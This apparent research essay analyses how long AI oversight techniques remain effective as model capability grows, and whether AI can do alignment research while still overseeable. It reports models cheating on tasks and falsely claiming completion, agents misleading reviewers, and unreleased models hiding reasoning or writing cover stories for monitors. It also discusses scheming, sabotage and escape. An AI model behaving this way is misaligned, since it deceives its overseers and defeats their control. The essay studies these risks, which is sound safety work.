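The doubling time is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A 10% change adds up to about a month over three doublings. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human testers were unusually fast or slow. That error cancels out if it affects the ceiling and the current model's horizon equally, but it may not if the two figures come from different sets of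 tasks. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or more than four months. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which could also change the doubling time.

Counting in doublings also makes more sense now than it did for earlier models. Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. The best models are now well past that range, and outside it each doubling adds roughly the same amount of difficulty.

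The doublings may not keep taking 3.6 months each. METR sees a good argument that horizons will eventually grow faster than exponentially, though there is little data on how much faster. Suppose each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Three doublings then take 9.8 months instead of 10.8, and six take 17 instead of 22. The total stays under 36 months however many doublings there are, so on this assumption even a technique with a very high ceiling would stop being effective within that time.

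If the limit is on the gap between the overseer and the overseen model, the range lasts longer, because the ceiling rises as the overseer improves. For example, the ceiling might rise by one doubling each time the overseer's horizon doubles. If the overseer's horizon doubles every 7.2 months and the overseen model's every 3.6, the overseen model approaches the ceiling half as fast as it would if the ceiling were fixed, and a remaining range of three doublings lasts 21.6 months. If both improve equally fast, the range never runs out.

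These estimates also cover only public models, because METR publishes a model's horizon only once the model is public. Developers use their models internally before that, so internal models may already have passed through part of a technique's range before the published figures show it.

### What a slowdown or a pause buys

A six-month pause in building more capable models keeps a technique effective for six more months, as long as the pause begins before a model passes the ceiling and nobody finds ways to get much more out of existing models. Halving the pace of growth adds 3.6 months for each doubling that remains before the ceiling, which comes to 10.8 months with three doublings left but only 3.6 with one left. A developer that acts late, when fewer than about 1.7 doublings remain, therefore gains more time from the pause.

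Growth could also slow because computing power becomes harder to add. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, note that time horizons and computing power both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. They assume that the computing power available for experiments determines how fast algorithms improve. Under this assumption, if computing power grows half as fast, so do time horizons. As a check, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the time horizon rose roughly linearly with training compute on logarithmic scales, though it levelled off somewhat for the largest models.

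They then applied the rule to OpenAI's own spending projections, under which growth in computing power slows from about 2028. In their forecast, models reach a 50% horizon of one working month (167 hours) in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

Those dates already look too late. The best public models in METR's November tests had horizons of up to 27 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, horizons would reach 167 hours in less than ten months, around September 2027. A slowdown starting in 2028 would then come too late to extend the time that a technique with a 167-hour ceiling stays effective.

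The forecast also assumes that AI systems will not speed up AI research without more computing power. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is some evidence that they are doing so. On one index of benchmark scores, Anthropic's progress has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it was before. METR thinks AI probably drove much of the gain, though EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports METR's broader estimate that the rate of progress has roughly doubled, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. A range expected to last 21 months would last 10.5 months at twice the rate, and between 7 and 16 months over the interval.

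Outsiders can't do much to narrow that interval, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. If AI labour accounts for much of the acceleration, limits on computing power would extend a technique's range by less than Whitfill and colleagues' rule implies.

### Early risk and later risk

Eleven months of good oversight would be very valuable if most of the danger fell within those months. Wentworth (2025) argues in *The Case Against AI Control Research* that most of the danger comes later. The essay is about research on control protocols, but its argument about value applies to any technique that stops working before superintelligence.

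Wentworth divides the future into two stages. The first is early transformative AI, which is roughly as capable as people and can greatly speed up research. The second is superintelligence, which Wentworth expects to kill or permanently disempower humanity unless someone first solves technical problems that nobody currently knows how to solve. Wentworth considers 2–20% a sensible range for the chance that early AI schemes against people and succeeds, but thinks this is a small part of the total danger.

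The essay contains no formula, but its simple version amounts to

survival = (1 − r<sub>1</sub>)(1 − r<sub>2</sub>)

where r<sub>1</sub> is the risk from early transformative AI and r<sub>2</sub> is the risk from superintelligence if humanity gets through the first stage. A technique with a ceiling between the stages reduces r<sub>1</sub> and has no direct effect on r<sub>2</sub>.

A commenter replied with made-up numbers. If r<sub>1</sub> is 10% and r<sub>2</sub> is 99%, the chance of survival is 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.9%. The commenter supposed that a billion dollars could either halve r<sub>1</sub> to 5% or cut r<sub>2</sub> to 98%, because each change roughly doubles the odds of surviving that stage. Halving r<sub>1</sub> would raise the overall chance of survival to 0.95%, while cutting r<sub>2</sub> would raise it to 1.8%.

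The reader took this as a reply to Wentworth, since both projects would be well worth a billion dollars. That seems partly right, because with eight billion people alive, raising the chance of survival by 0.05 percentage points saves about four million lives on average. But work on the second stage gains 18 times as much, so anyone with limited money or researchers should fund it first. The reply therefore undermines the claim that work on early AI has little value, but it also supports the claim that other work has more.

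The picture changes if superintelligence is less dangerous. The table repeats the calculation with r<sub>2</sub> at 20%.

| What the money achieves | Survival, r<sub>2</sub> starting at 99% | Survival, r<sub>2</sub> starting at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9% | 72% |
| Halves r<sub>1</sub> to 5% | 0.95% | 76% |
| Cuts r<sub>2</sub> by one percentage point | 1.8% | 72.9% |
| Doubles the odds of surviving the second stage | 1.8% | 80% |

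Cutting r<sub>2</sub> by one percentage point doubles the chance of survival when r<sub>2</sub> is 99% but barely changes it when r<sub>2</sub> is 20%. Halving r<sub>1</sub> helps more than this cut whenever r<sub>2</sub> is below about 82%.

The bottom row complicates this. When r<sub>2</sub> is 99%, doubling the odds of surviving the second stage cuts its risk by about one point. When r<sub>2</sub> is 20%, doubling the odds cuts the risk to about 11%, which beats halving r<sub>1</sub>. If a billion dollars always doubled the odds at the stage it was spent on, the riskier stage would always be the better choice. The ranking therefore depends on both r<sub>2</sub> and how much progress the money buys, and nobody has good estimates of either.

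### When the first stage changes the second

The calculations so far assume that r<sub>2</sub> doesn't depend on what happens in the first stage. But the main hope for overseeing early AI is that people could use it to make superintelligence safer. Wentworth doubts that the resulting research would be reliable. Suppose good oversight halves r<sub>1</sub> to 5%, and the research it makes possible lowers r<sub>2</sub> from 99% to 95%. The chance of survival is then 0.95 × 0.05, or 4.75%, which is more than five times the starting figure and well above the 1.8% from spending the money directly on r<sub>2</sub>.

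Almost none of that gain comes from avoiding an early catastrophe. The lower r<sub>1</sub> by itself accounts for 0.05 of the 3.85 percentage points, and the rest depends on the drop in r<sub>2</sub>. Oversight of early AI matches the direct spending even if it lowers r<sub>2</sub> by less than four points, to 98.1%.

The first stage could affect r<sub>2</sub> in other ways. Buck Shlegeris, a leading proponent of control research, replied to Wentworth that escaped AI systems might push developers into building superintelligence when they would otherwise have held back. Preventing an escape would then lower r<sub>2</sub> as well as r<sub>1</sub>. Shlegeris said such dynamics make the value of control research hard to calculate, and had not tried to justify a figure in detail. But Shlegeris thought preventing early AI from escaping or massively sabotaging research was so clearly useful that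 Wentworth's argument was no reason to give control less than about 20% of safety research effort. Shlegeris also expects some control techniques to reduce risk from "moderately superintelligent" models, so their ceiling may not fall neatly between the two stages.

About eight months later, Wentworth replied that the two had identified their real disagreement but hadn't debated it. Shlegeris thinks scheming by early AI is fairly likely and hard to prevent, while Wentworth thinks it is either unlikely or easy to fix compared with the other problems. In the formula, this is partly a disagreement about r<sub>1</sub>, which the numerical reply set at 10%.

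Wentworth also considers a version with more than two stages, in which each generation of AI must help make the next one safe. If there are five generations and each carries a 10% risk, the chance of surviving all five is 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 59%. A technique that halves the risk for the first two generations raises this to 66%, and one whose ceiling is a generation higher raises it to 69%. When the risks are equal, each generation below the ceiling raises the chance of survival by about the same proportion. If the risk rises with capability, covering the last generation below the ceiling is worth more than covering the first, and raising the ceiling helps more than improving reliability for models already well below it.

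### The half-life of repeated oversight

A developer relies on oversight many times, and small risks accumulate. Engels and colleagues consider a case in which oversight must succeed at regular intervals of length τ and any failure means losing control permanently. If each round fails with probability p, the chance of still being in control after time t is

P(t) = (1 − p)<sup>t/τ</sup>

Setting this to one half gives the half-life of control:

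t<sub>½</sub> = τ × log(½) / log(1 − p)

With a 1% chance of failure per round, the probability of having kept control falls to 50% after about 69 rounds. With a 10% chance, it takes about 7. When the chance of failure per round, p, is small, this half-life is about 0.69/p rounds. A developer can keep control for longer by making each round safer or by having fewer rounds, and Engels and colleagues think policy and system design could greatly affect how often the risk arises.

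How long 69 rounds last depends on how often the risk arises. If it arises once a month, they last nearly six years. If it arises only when a new generation of models appears, and that happens every 3.6 months, they last about 21 years.

For a technique with a range of 11 months, the chance of getting to the end of the range is more useful than either figure. With monthly rounds, that chance is about 90% if each round has a 1% risk and 32% if each has a 10% risk. Beyond the range, the technique no longer meets the required reliability, so the old value of p doesn't apply.

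The formula also assumes that p stays constant, but a technique should fail more often as it nears its ceiling. If p starts at 1% and doubles every round, the chance of keeping control drops below one half after six rounds, compared with 69 if p stays at 1%. A half-life calculated from a technique's early performance could therefore be far too long.

It could also be too pessimistic, because p is the chance of a permanent loss of control and most failures of oversight would be less serious. If a model tries to escape in 1% of rounds and a monitor misses 1% of those attempts, p is 0.01% and the half-life is nearly 7,000 rounds. Any chance of recovering from an escape would make the half-life longer still.

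At half the November pace, three doublings take 21.6 months. If the 1% risk arises every month regardless of progress, the chance of getting through the whole range falls from 90% to about 80%. Slower progress then helps only if the extra time lowers r<sub>2</sub> enough to make up for this. If the risk comes only with new generations of models, the extra months add no risk.

### Combining techniques

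A developer can use two techniques in succession, to cover more levels of capability, or together, to miss fewer failures at the same level.

Suppose one technique works for horizons of 1 to 8 hours and another for 8 to 64 hours. Together they cover six doublings, or 21.6 months at the November pace. If the second technique's floor is actually 16 hours, the developer has no effective technique for one doubling, or 3.6 months.

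Ranges that only just meet are risky, because the estimates of the first technique's ceiling and the second's floor could both be wrong. As calculated earlier, a developer that retests monthly needs a margin of three-quarters of a doubling below the estimated ceiling. If the estimate of the second technique's floor could also be wrong by half a doubling, the two ranges need to overlap by 1.25 doublings. In this example, the second technique would have to start working at about 3.4 hours instead of 8. The overlap takes up 4.5 months of the combined range, but it lets the developer test the new technique while the old one still works.

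Where ranges overlap, the techniques can back each other up. If two monitors each miss 10% of misconduct and their misses are independent, they both miss only 1%. If they always miss the same cases, the second monitor adds nothing. With a correlation of ρ between their misses, the share that gets past both is

p<sup>2</sup> + ρp(1 − p)

where p is now the share that each one misses. At the average correlation of 0.21 that Hossain and colleagues found among AI judges, the pair misses 2.9%, nearly three times the figure for independent monitors. Even that may be optimistic if the overseen model is looking for something neither monitor will catch, since it would then choose the cases where their weaknesses coincide. False alarms also build up when either monitor can raise one. Two independent monitors with false-alarm rates of 1.5% flag about 3% of harmless work between them.

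The range of a combination of techniques depends on the reliability required. Suppose one monitor catches 90% of misconduct up to a horizon of 8 hours and is useless beyond that, while a second does the same up to 32 hours. If the developer requires 85%, the second monitor alone works up to 32 hours, and adding the first doesn't extend that range. If the developer requires 98%, neither monitor is good enough alone. The pair is good enough only up to 8 hours, where it catches 99% provided the monitors' misses are independent.

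Techniques can also share a ceiling. Two monitors that both read the chain of thought may catch different things today, but both lose their evidence once models no longer need to write their reasoning down. A developer that wants coverage past that point should pair one of them with a technique that relies on different evidence, even if that technique is less accurate.

### Money and delay

A short range makes a technique expensive because the developer spreads the cost of building it over fewer months of use. Suppose a technique costs $20 million and takes four months to build, then costs $1 million a month to run, and its range is three doublings from the day work begins. At the November pace, the range lasts 10.8 months, which leaves 6.8 months of use at about $3.9 million a month. If progress is twice as fast, the range lasts 5.4 months, which leaves 1.4 months of use at about $15 million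 a month. The time in use falls by almost four-fifths when the range halves, because the technique still takes four months to build.

Running costs may also rise as models approach the ceiling. METR expects that a model whose time horizon doubles will probably need human help less often but fail in more complex ways, so each intervention will take more work.

Testing also takes time. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model's time horizon, and two weeks is about an eighth of the current doubling time. A developer can either lose those weeks waiting for the result or use the model in the meantime, relying on a range it hasn't checked.

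Delay does more harm if it lets a less careful competitor get ahead. Suppose oversight cuts a developer's r<sub>1</sub> from 10% to 5% but slows the developer down, so that a rival with an r<sub>1</sub> of 20% might build the technology first. If the chance of being overtaken rises from zero to one in three, the average risk is 10% again, and oversight has no net benefit. This assumes that only the first developer to build the technology matters. If the rival adopts the same technique, or both slow down together, most of the harm from delay disappears.

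### False confidence

A technique could be worse than nothing if it leads a developer to build models that the developer would otherwise have avoided. Wentworth describes one of the main routes to disaster as early AI convincing people that they can handle stronger AI.

In the two-stage formula, this raises r<sub>2</sub>. If r<sub>1</sub> is 10% and r<sub>2</sub> is 99%, a rise in r<sub>2</sub> to about 99.05% cancels out the benefit of halving r<sub>1</sub>. If r<sub>2</sub> is 20%, it would have to rise to more than 24% to do the same. People who share Wentworth's pessimism about superintelligence should therefore worry much more about false confidence than people who don't.

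Readers of Wentworth's essay disagreed about whether oversight of early AI would make people too confident. One feared that it would prevent minor disasters that would otherwise have alarmed people. Another thought that AI systems kept under control for longer could provide convincing evidence that racing to superintelligence is dangerous, and so make people more careful. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether developers publish what their monitors catch.

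False confidence can also do harm within the first stage. Suppose a developer without a good technique would be cautious and face a 10% risk of catastrophe. With the technique, the risk is 1% below the ceiling, but 50% if the developer passes the ceiling without noticing and carries on as before. If q is the chance that this happens, the overall risk is 1% × (1 − q) + 50% × q, which exceeds 10% when q is above about 18%. At the November pace, a developer that overestimates its ceiling by one doubling will be above the true ceiling for 3.6 months before it reaches the estimated one and knows to stop.

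Noticing when a technique has stopped working can matter more than a high ceiling. If the developer has a 20% chance of passing the ceiling without noticing, the risk in this example is 10.8%, slightly higher than with no technique. If the developer would always notice and go back to being cautious, the same technique lowers the risk to 2.8%. Even with a lower ceiling that the developer has a 30% chance of passing, the risk is only 3.7% if the developer would always notice and go back to being cautious.

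## Whether AI can be both useful enough and still overseeable

In the two-stage calculation, almost all the benefit of overseeing early AI came from using that AI to make later systems safer. An oversight technique that fails above some capability level is therefore much more useful if it works on AI that is good at safety research. If it fails before AI gets that good, it still gives people more time, but they have to solve the remaining problems with little help from AI.

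### The safety range and the sweet spot

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith worked through this problem in a series of essays in 2025. In the simplest version of his account, every AI system can be ranked on a single scale of capability. A developer's capability frontier is the most powerful system it has built or deployed so far. The developer's safety range extends up to the most powerful system it could build or deploy safely. The developer has to keep the frontier inside the range. Carlsmith names three things that help: safety progress, which extends the range; risk evaluation, which shows where the range ends; and capability restraint, the ability to hold back until the range has grown.

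The safety range resembles a capability ceiling, but it depends on all of a developer's safeguards together, including any success in giving the AI good motives. Carlsmith acknowledges this picture is crude. Capability has many dimensions, "safely" depends on how much risk one accepts, and a careful developer can stay within its range while a rival does not.

*AI for AI safety* (Carlsmith, 2025) bases its argument on two feedback loops. In one, AI speeds up capabilities research, which produces better AI, which speeds up the research further. In the other, developers do safety research with AI they can safely use, which lets them safely use more capable AI. If capabilities research uses AI labour while safety research has to rely on people, frontier AI will probably soon become too capable for developers to use safely, unless they restrain capabilities development.

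Carlsmith's "sweet spot" is the capability range in which AI can radically improve safety progress, risk evaluation or restraint, but cannot disempower humanity, given the measures people have taken to prevent it. He calls the range beyond it the "spicy zone", where AI could disempower humanity and people rely on it to choose not to. Developers could still use AI for safety research there, but only after enough progress on shaping its motives. The danger in this zone is greater if AI could disempower humanity in many different ways, or if a few copies could do it alone.

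### The condition for a usable window

Let u be the lowest capability at which AI can make a large difference to safety research, and let c be the highest capability at which developers' oversight of it stays effective. The usable window runs from u to c, so it exists only if u is less than c.

People overseeing an AI that does research have to stop it from causing harm and judge whether its research is right. The ceiling c is the capability level above which they can no longer do both. A monitor might keep a model from escaping even when the model is far too capable for people to judge its work.

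In the number lines below, the ceiling stays at a time horizon of 128 hours and only u, the point where AI becomes useful, changes. U marks that point, C marks the ceiling, and the double line marks the window.

```
Hours     8     16    32    64    128   256
Wide      ------U=================C------
Narrow    ------------------U=====C------
Empty     ------------------------C-----U
```

At the November 2026 rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, the wide window lasts 10.8 months and the narrow one lasts 3.6 months. Keeping a safety margin of three-quarters of a doubling would shorten them to 8.1 months and less than one month. In the case on the bottom line, AI becomes useful only after developers have lost the ability to oversee it.

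Better oversight raises c, the highest capability at which oversight still works, and better methods of getting good work out of a model lower u, the lowest capability at which a model is useful enough. Both changes widen the window between u and c. But AI that can speed up safety research can probably speed up capabilities research too, so models may cross that window faster than they approached it.

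Carlsmith therefore suggests that if developers can manage only a limited pause, the best time for it may be inside the sweet spot. Suppose AI in the sweet spot makes safety research five times as fast. A six-month pause before u yields six months of research at human speed, while the same pause inside the sweet spot yields the equivalent of 30 months. Carlsmith doesn't treat this as decisive. Early pauses could make later ones easier by giving companies and governments practice, and a developer that races to the end of the sweet spot, promising to stop there, may not keep its promise.

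### The case that the window is empty or unusable

The window would be empty if any AI capable of transforming safety research could also overpower people. The two abilities overlap. For example, an AI that can help its developers find holes in a monitoring system could also exploit those holes.

Wentworth is pessimistic for a different reason, which applies even if early AI never schemes. In his scenario, a lab asks early AI how to align a superintelligence, or make it reliably act as people intend. The AI produces "slop", Wentworth's term for work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. The lab can't test the answer by building a superintelligence, because a failure could kill everyone, and its researchers have experience only with weaker systems. They conclude that they have solved the problem, let the AI improve itself, and discover the mistake too late or never. Although the early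 AI doesn't escape, the window is still empty because people lose the ability to check the research too early.

AISI researchers Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) develop this worry into a detailed argument in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They imagine each generation of AI helping people estimate the probability that the next generation is scheming, or covertly pursuing a hidden goal. Making that estimate involves "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. For example, researchers must decide how much they can infer from a test result about behaviour in situations too dangerous to test, and must combine many results that share assumptions.

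Combining test results incorrectly can lead to very large errors. Suppose researchers start with a 20% chance that a new model is scheming. The model then passes five tests, each of which an honest model would always pass and a scheming model would pass 20% of the time. If the tests are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 1 in 12,500. But suppose there is a 5% chance that all five tests rest on the same false assumption, which would let a scheming model pass every one. The chance of scheming is then about 1 in 80. A team that overlooked the shared assumption would underestimate the chance of scheming by a factor of more than 150, even if it reported every test result correctly.

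People make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI mistakes to be harder to catch. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Some AI errors will also be unlike human ones. For example, an AI might tip off the model it is testing by naming a file "scheming_test.py", which a human researcher would be unlikely to do.

When current models can't complete a task, they often make it look as if they have. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' figures showing that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time, and that GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such a task in 29% of samples. Reviewers can still catch many errors of this kind fairly easily, so the figures don't show that c is already too low.

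In most sciences, later experiments expose earlier mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research can't count on this, because an overconfident assessment could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

A capability range in which AI is both useful enough and still overseeable doesn't help if developers go straight through it. Carlsmith worries that AI will become good at capabilities research well before it becomes good at safety research. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) gives some support for this, stating that current training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than ones that are hard to quantify.

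Competition also makes it hard to stop. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who increasingly believe they cannot safely slow the race on their own. Pachocki's essay, for example, says that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and that OpenAI is directing its research towards self-improving AI because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier.

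### The case that developers can use it

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith sets the target at AI that safely does alignment research as well as the best human experts, which should be much easier to oversee than a superintelligence. Carlsmith also expects any AI capable of escaping human control to be capable of such research. If so, someone will probably have suitable AI for at least a while before a disaster. This is a reason to think u comes before the danger point, but it gives little basis for estimating how long before.

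As for whether people could check the research, Carlsmith divides it by how people judge it.

| Kind of research | How people judge it | Example from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | Whether a score improved | Reducing how often a model exploits errors in its reward |
| Normal science | Experiments, predictions and mathematics | Finding out how a trained behaviour carries over to new situations |
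| Conceptual | Thinking and arguing | Judging whether the evidence as a whole shows that a model is safe |

People have a good record of judging experimental work and a poor one of judging conceptual work. Carlsmith proposes automating the experimental work first, then using it to build better ways of checking conceptual work. Thousands of AI systems working as researchers could test oversight methods, study how models behave on tasks that people can check, and learn to read models' internal activity. That would let people judge the AI researcher as well as its output, much as they trust a colleague's work partly because they know how the colleague works.

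Companies that use AI in other fields, such as biology or software, will want some of the same tools because they also need to know whether its work is good. But Carlsmith accepts that these tools may arrive too late, and that problems with alignment research may be harder to spot.

This answers much of Wentworth's argument, but not all of it. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that developing expert-level AI researchers won't require major conceptual advances that nobody can test. But someone still has to combine the evidence into a judgement that those AI researchers are safe to use. Carlsmith agrees that this is partly conceptual work, and Bowkis and colleagues expect people to fail at this task without noticing.

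If the AI is scheming, the plan gets harder, because the AI might sabotage the research or hold back its best ideas. Carlsmith hopes that scheming won't arise by default or that developers can detect and prevent it. The third possibility is to get good research from AI that schemes anyway, which Carlsmith finds "quite scary". Carlsmith's only answer to shortages of time and money is to do the work and make the time.

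Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes a way to test whether the AI researcher itself is safe. A developer trains a model, then audits it with perhaps half a dozen largely independent methods, such as examining its internal activity and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If any method finds signs of misalignment, the developer looks for the cause, returns to an earlier point in training and tries again. The developer keeps monitoring the model after release. Any single method may be unreliable, but the essay argues that a model of roughly human-expert ability is unlikely to evade them all.

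Repeating this loop has a cost, as the essay acknowledges, because it selects for models that slip past the audits. Suppose each attempt produces a misaligned model with probability m, the audits together miss such a model with probability e, and an aligned model always passes. The developer keeps the first model that passes. The probability that this model is misaligned is

me / (me + 1 − m)

The table sets e at 1%.

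| Chance that an attempt is misaligned | Average attempts needed | Chance that the model kept is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1% |
| 90% | 9 | 8% |
| 99% | 50 | 50% |

The same audits can therefore give strong or worthless assurance, depending on how often training goes wrong. Needing many attempts is a warning sign, even when a model finally passes. The formula assumes that attempts are independent. Learning the cause of each failure would lower m, while adjustments that only hide the symptoms would raise e.

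Anthropic states a ceiling for its proposal. Once models are much better than people at reasoning about AI safety, they may find ways around the audits that no human tester could have anticipated. The plan is to have human-level AI researchers working on better methods by then, so it depends on u being below that ceiling. It also depended on models doing little more unwritten reasoning than they did when Anthropic published it, in the period of Claude 3.7. GPT-6 Astra's jump to about 40 minutes has made that assumption weaker.

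A developer may also be able to keep oversight effective at higher capability levels by paying for more human review. This should help if oversight fails mainly because reviewers run out of time, as some researchers believe. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, put the cost of an AI researcher at about $4 an hour and paid their human researchers $150 an hour. At those rates, five AI researchers working for 48 hours would cost $960, the price of about six hours of human review. Spending ten times as much on review as on the research would buy about 64 hours of review for $9,600. The extra time would help with errors that reviewers miss through haste, but much less with errors that come from a mistaken belief all the reviewers share.

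### Anthropic's test on ten alignment failures

Chen and colleagues' study is also the most direct test so far of whether AI can do useful alignment research. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train small open models out of ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, power seeking, reward hacking and sycophancy.

For each kind, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier work, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. A monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained the model for about half an hour, and a separate program scored it on three to five benchmarks whose questions the agents never saw.

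A method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. The researchers combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, so a method that left even one benchmark unimproved scored zero overall. They also tested the best methods on a benchmark hidden from the agents and in automated audits, where another model invented new situations to provoke the misbehaviour.

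Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. The best method beat the untrained model on the secret benchmark for all ten failures. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, and the audits found less misbehaviour in almost every case.

The agents also did better than people, though the comparison was uneven. Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method, and together they covered seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human proposal on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But each researcher submitted one idea without seeing how it performed, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, which favours lucky scores. Giving agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference.

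These results put u fairly low for research with a clear score, since a publicly released model was already good enough. They are much weaker evidence about research that people have to assess with their own judgement. People had already identified the ten failures and chosen how to measure them, and the choice of measure mattered because improvements didn't generalise when agents optimised a single benchmark. Chen and colleagues say that their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. The version on Anthropic's blog is called *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the paper's title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterised failures.

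A clear score can still leave out losses in a model's other abilities. The researchers rejected any method that significantly reduced a model's general ability, but their test could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Models' ability to follow instructions fell with all ten winning methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points with five of them. The researchers also didn't test whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

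In a second experiment, the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to improve an early version of Opus 4.8. It raised the model's score on an alignment audit to 65%, close to the released version's 72%. This resembles Carlsmith's safety loop, in which one generation of AI helps make a stronger one safe. The result is more encouraging than the April 2026 test, in which a method that worked on small models made no clear difference to Claude Sonnet 4. However, Sonnet 5 chose among more than 50 attempts using the same kind of audit that supplied the final score, so some of the gain may come from fitting the audit. The two models were also close in capability, scoring 156 and 158 on Epoch AI's index.

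Oversight of the agents seems to have worked. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and none of these became a reported result. In two-thirds of them, the agent just resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a better score by luck. In others, it tried to mislead the reviewer about a banned plan. But the count includes only the cheating that the monitor caught, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

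### Models inside the companies

The most capable models may be harder to oversee. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at the two companies. They said the companies had unreleased models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some of these models reportedly hid their reasoning entirely or wrote a misleading "cover story" for their monitors. Employees disagreed about whether the problem could be fixed, and some wanted the companies to stop training new models.

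The sources are anonymous and the article gives no test results, so nobody can use it to locate a ceiling. But it is consistent with AISI's measurements and with Pachocki's statement that OpenAI can rely less and less on reading its models' chains of thought.

If the sources are right, both companies have models beyond what they can reliably oversee. Weaker models can already do some useful safety research, so the window wouldn't be empty, but the sources' account would suggest that the companies didn't stop inside it. Keeping the strongest models internal wouldn't solve the problem, because the research in question happens inside the company. Anthropic told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. It also said it might slow down or hold back, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security. OpenAI said it had adopted new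 safety requirements that could slow its releases.

People still seem to do most of the work that is hardest to check. Fortune (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that more than half of the tasks its agents completed in four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level research planning made up very little of the work that OpenAI's researchers gave to agents.

### Observations that would decide between the two sides

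Both sides expect AI to do well at research with a clear score, so further successes of that kind are weak evidence for either view. Better evidence comes from cases where people must judge research before they can test it, but can test it later. Carlsmith notes that this has already happened with some theories about deception and oversight. A developer could ask its AI researchers to predict how a new training method will change a model's behaviour in unfamiliar situations, have people rate the arguments, and then run the experiment. If the arguments that reviewers trust usually turn out to be right, people can still check such work. If reviewers find the wrong arguments just as convincing, Wentworth's fear is justified, at least for that kind of question.

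Developers could also plant serious errors in AI-written safety research and measure how many the reviewers find. A detection rate that held steady as the AI improved would support Carlsmith's view, while a falling rate would show that the AI was nearing the end of the range in which reviewers can oversee it. Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, because training tends to leave in place the natural errors that people overlook. Developers should therefore also count the mistakes later found in research their reviewers had approved.

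A developer can use each new model to check its overall safety assessment. Suppose it estimates a 5% chance, for each model, of discovering a serious new kind of misconduct after release, and then makes such a discovery in three of its next five models. If the estimates were right and the cases independent, the chance of this would be less than 1 in 800. The developer should then stop relying on its assessments, even if each one looked careful.

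It would be a bad sign for Anthropic's bumpers if each generation of models needed more attempts to pass the audits. It would be worse if testers who know all the audits could build a misaligned model that passes every one. The essay points out that failing to build such a model is only indirect evidence of safety, because a model can be misaligned in so many ways.

Developers decide whether to stop increasing capabilities while their AI is both useful enough and still overseeable. A company could name a capability level in advance, stay below it even when its rivals don't, and publish how much of its AI labour goes to safety research in the meantime. If that share stays small, oversight that works up to a high level of capability will do little to make the next generation safer.
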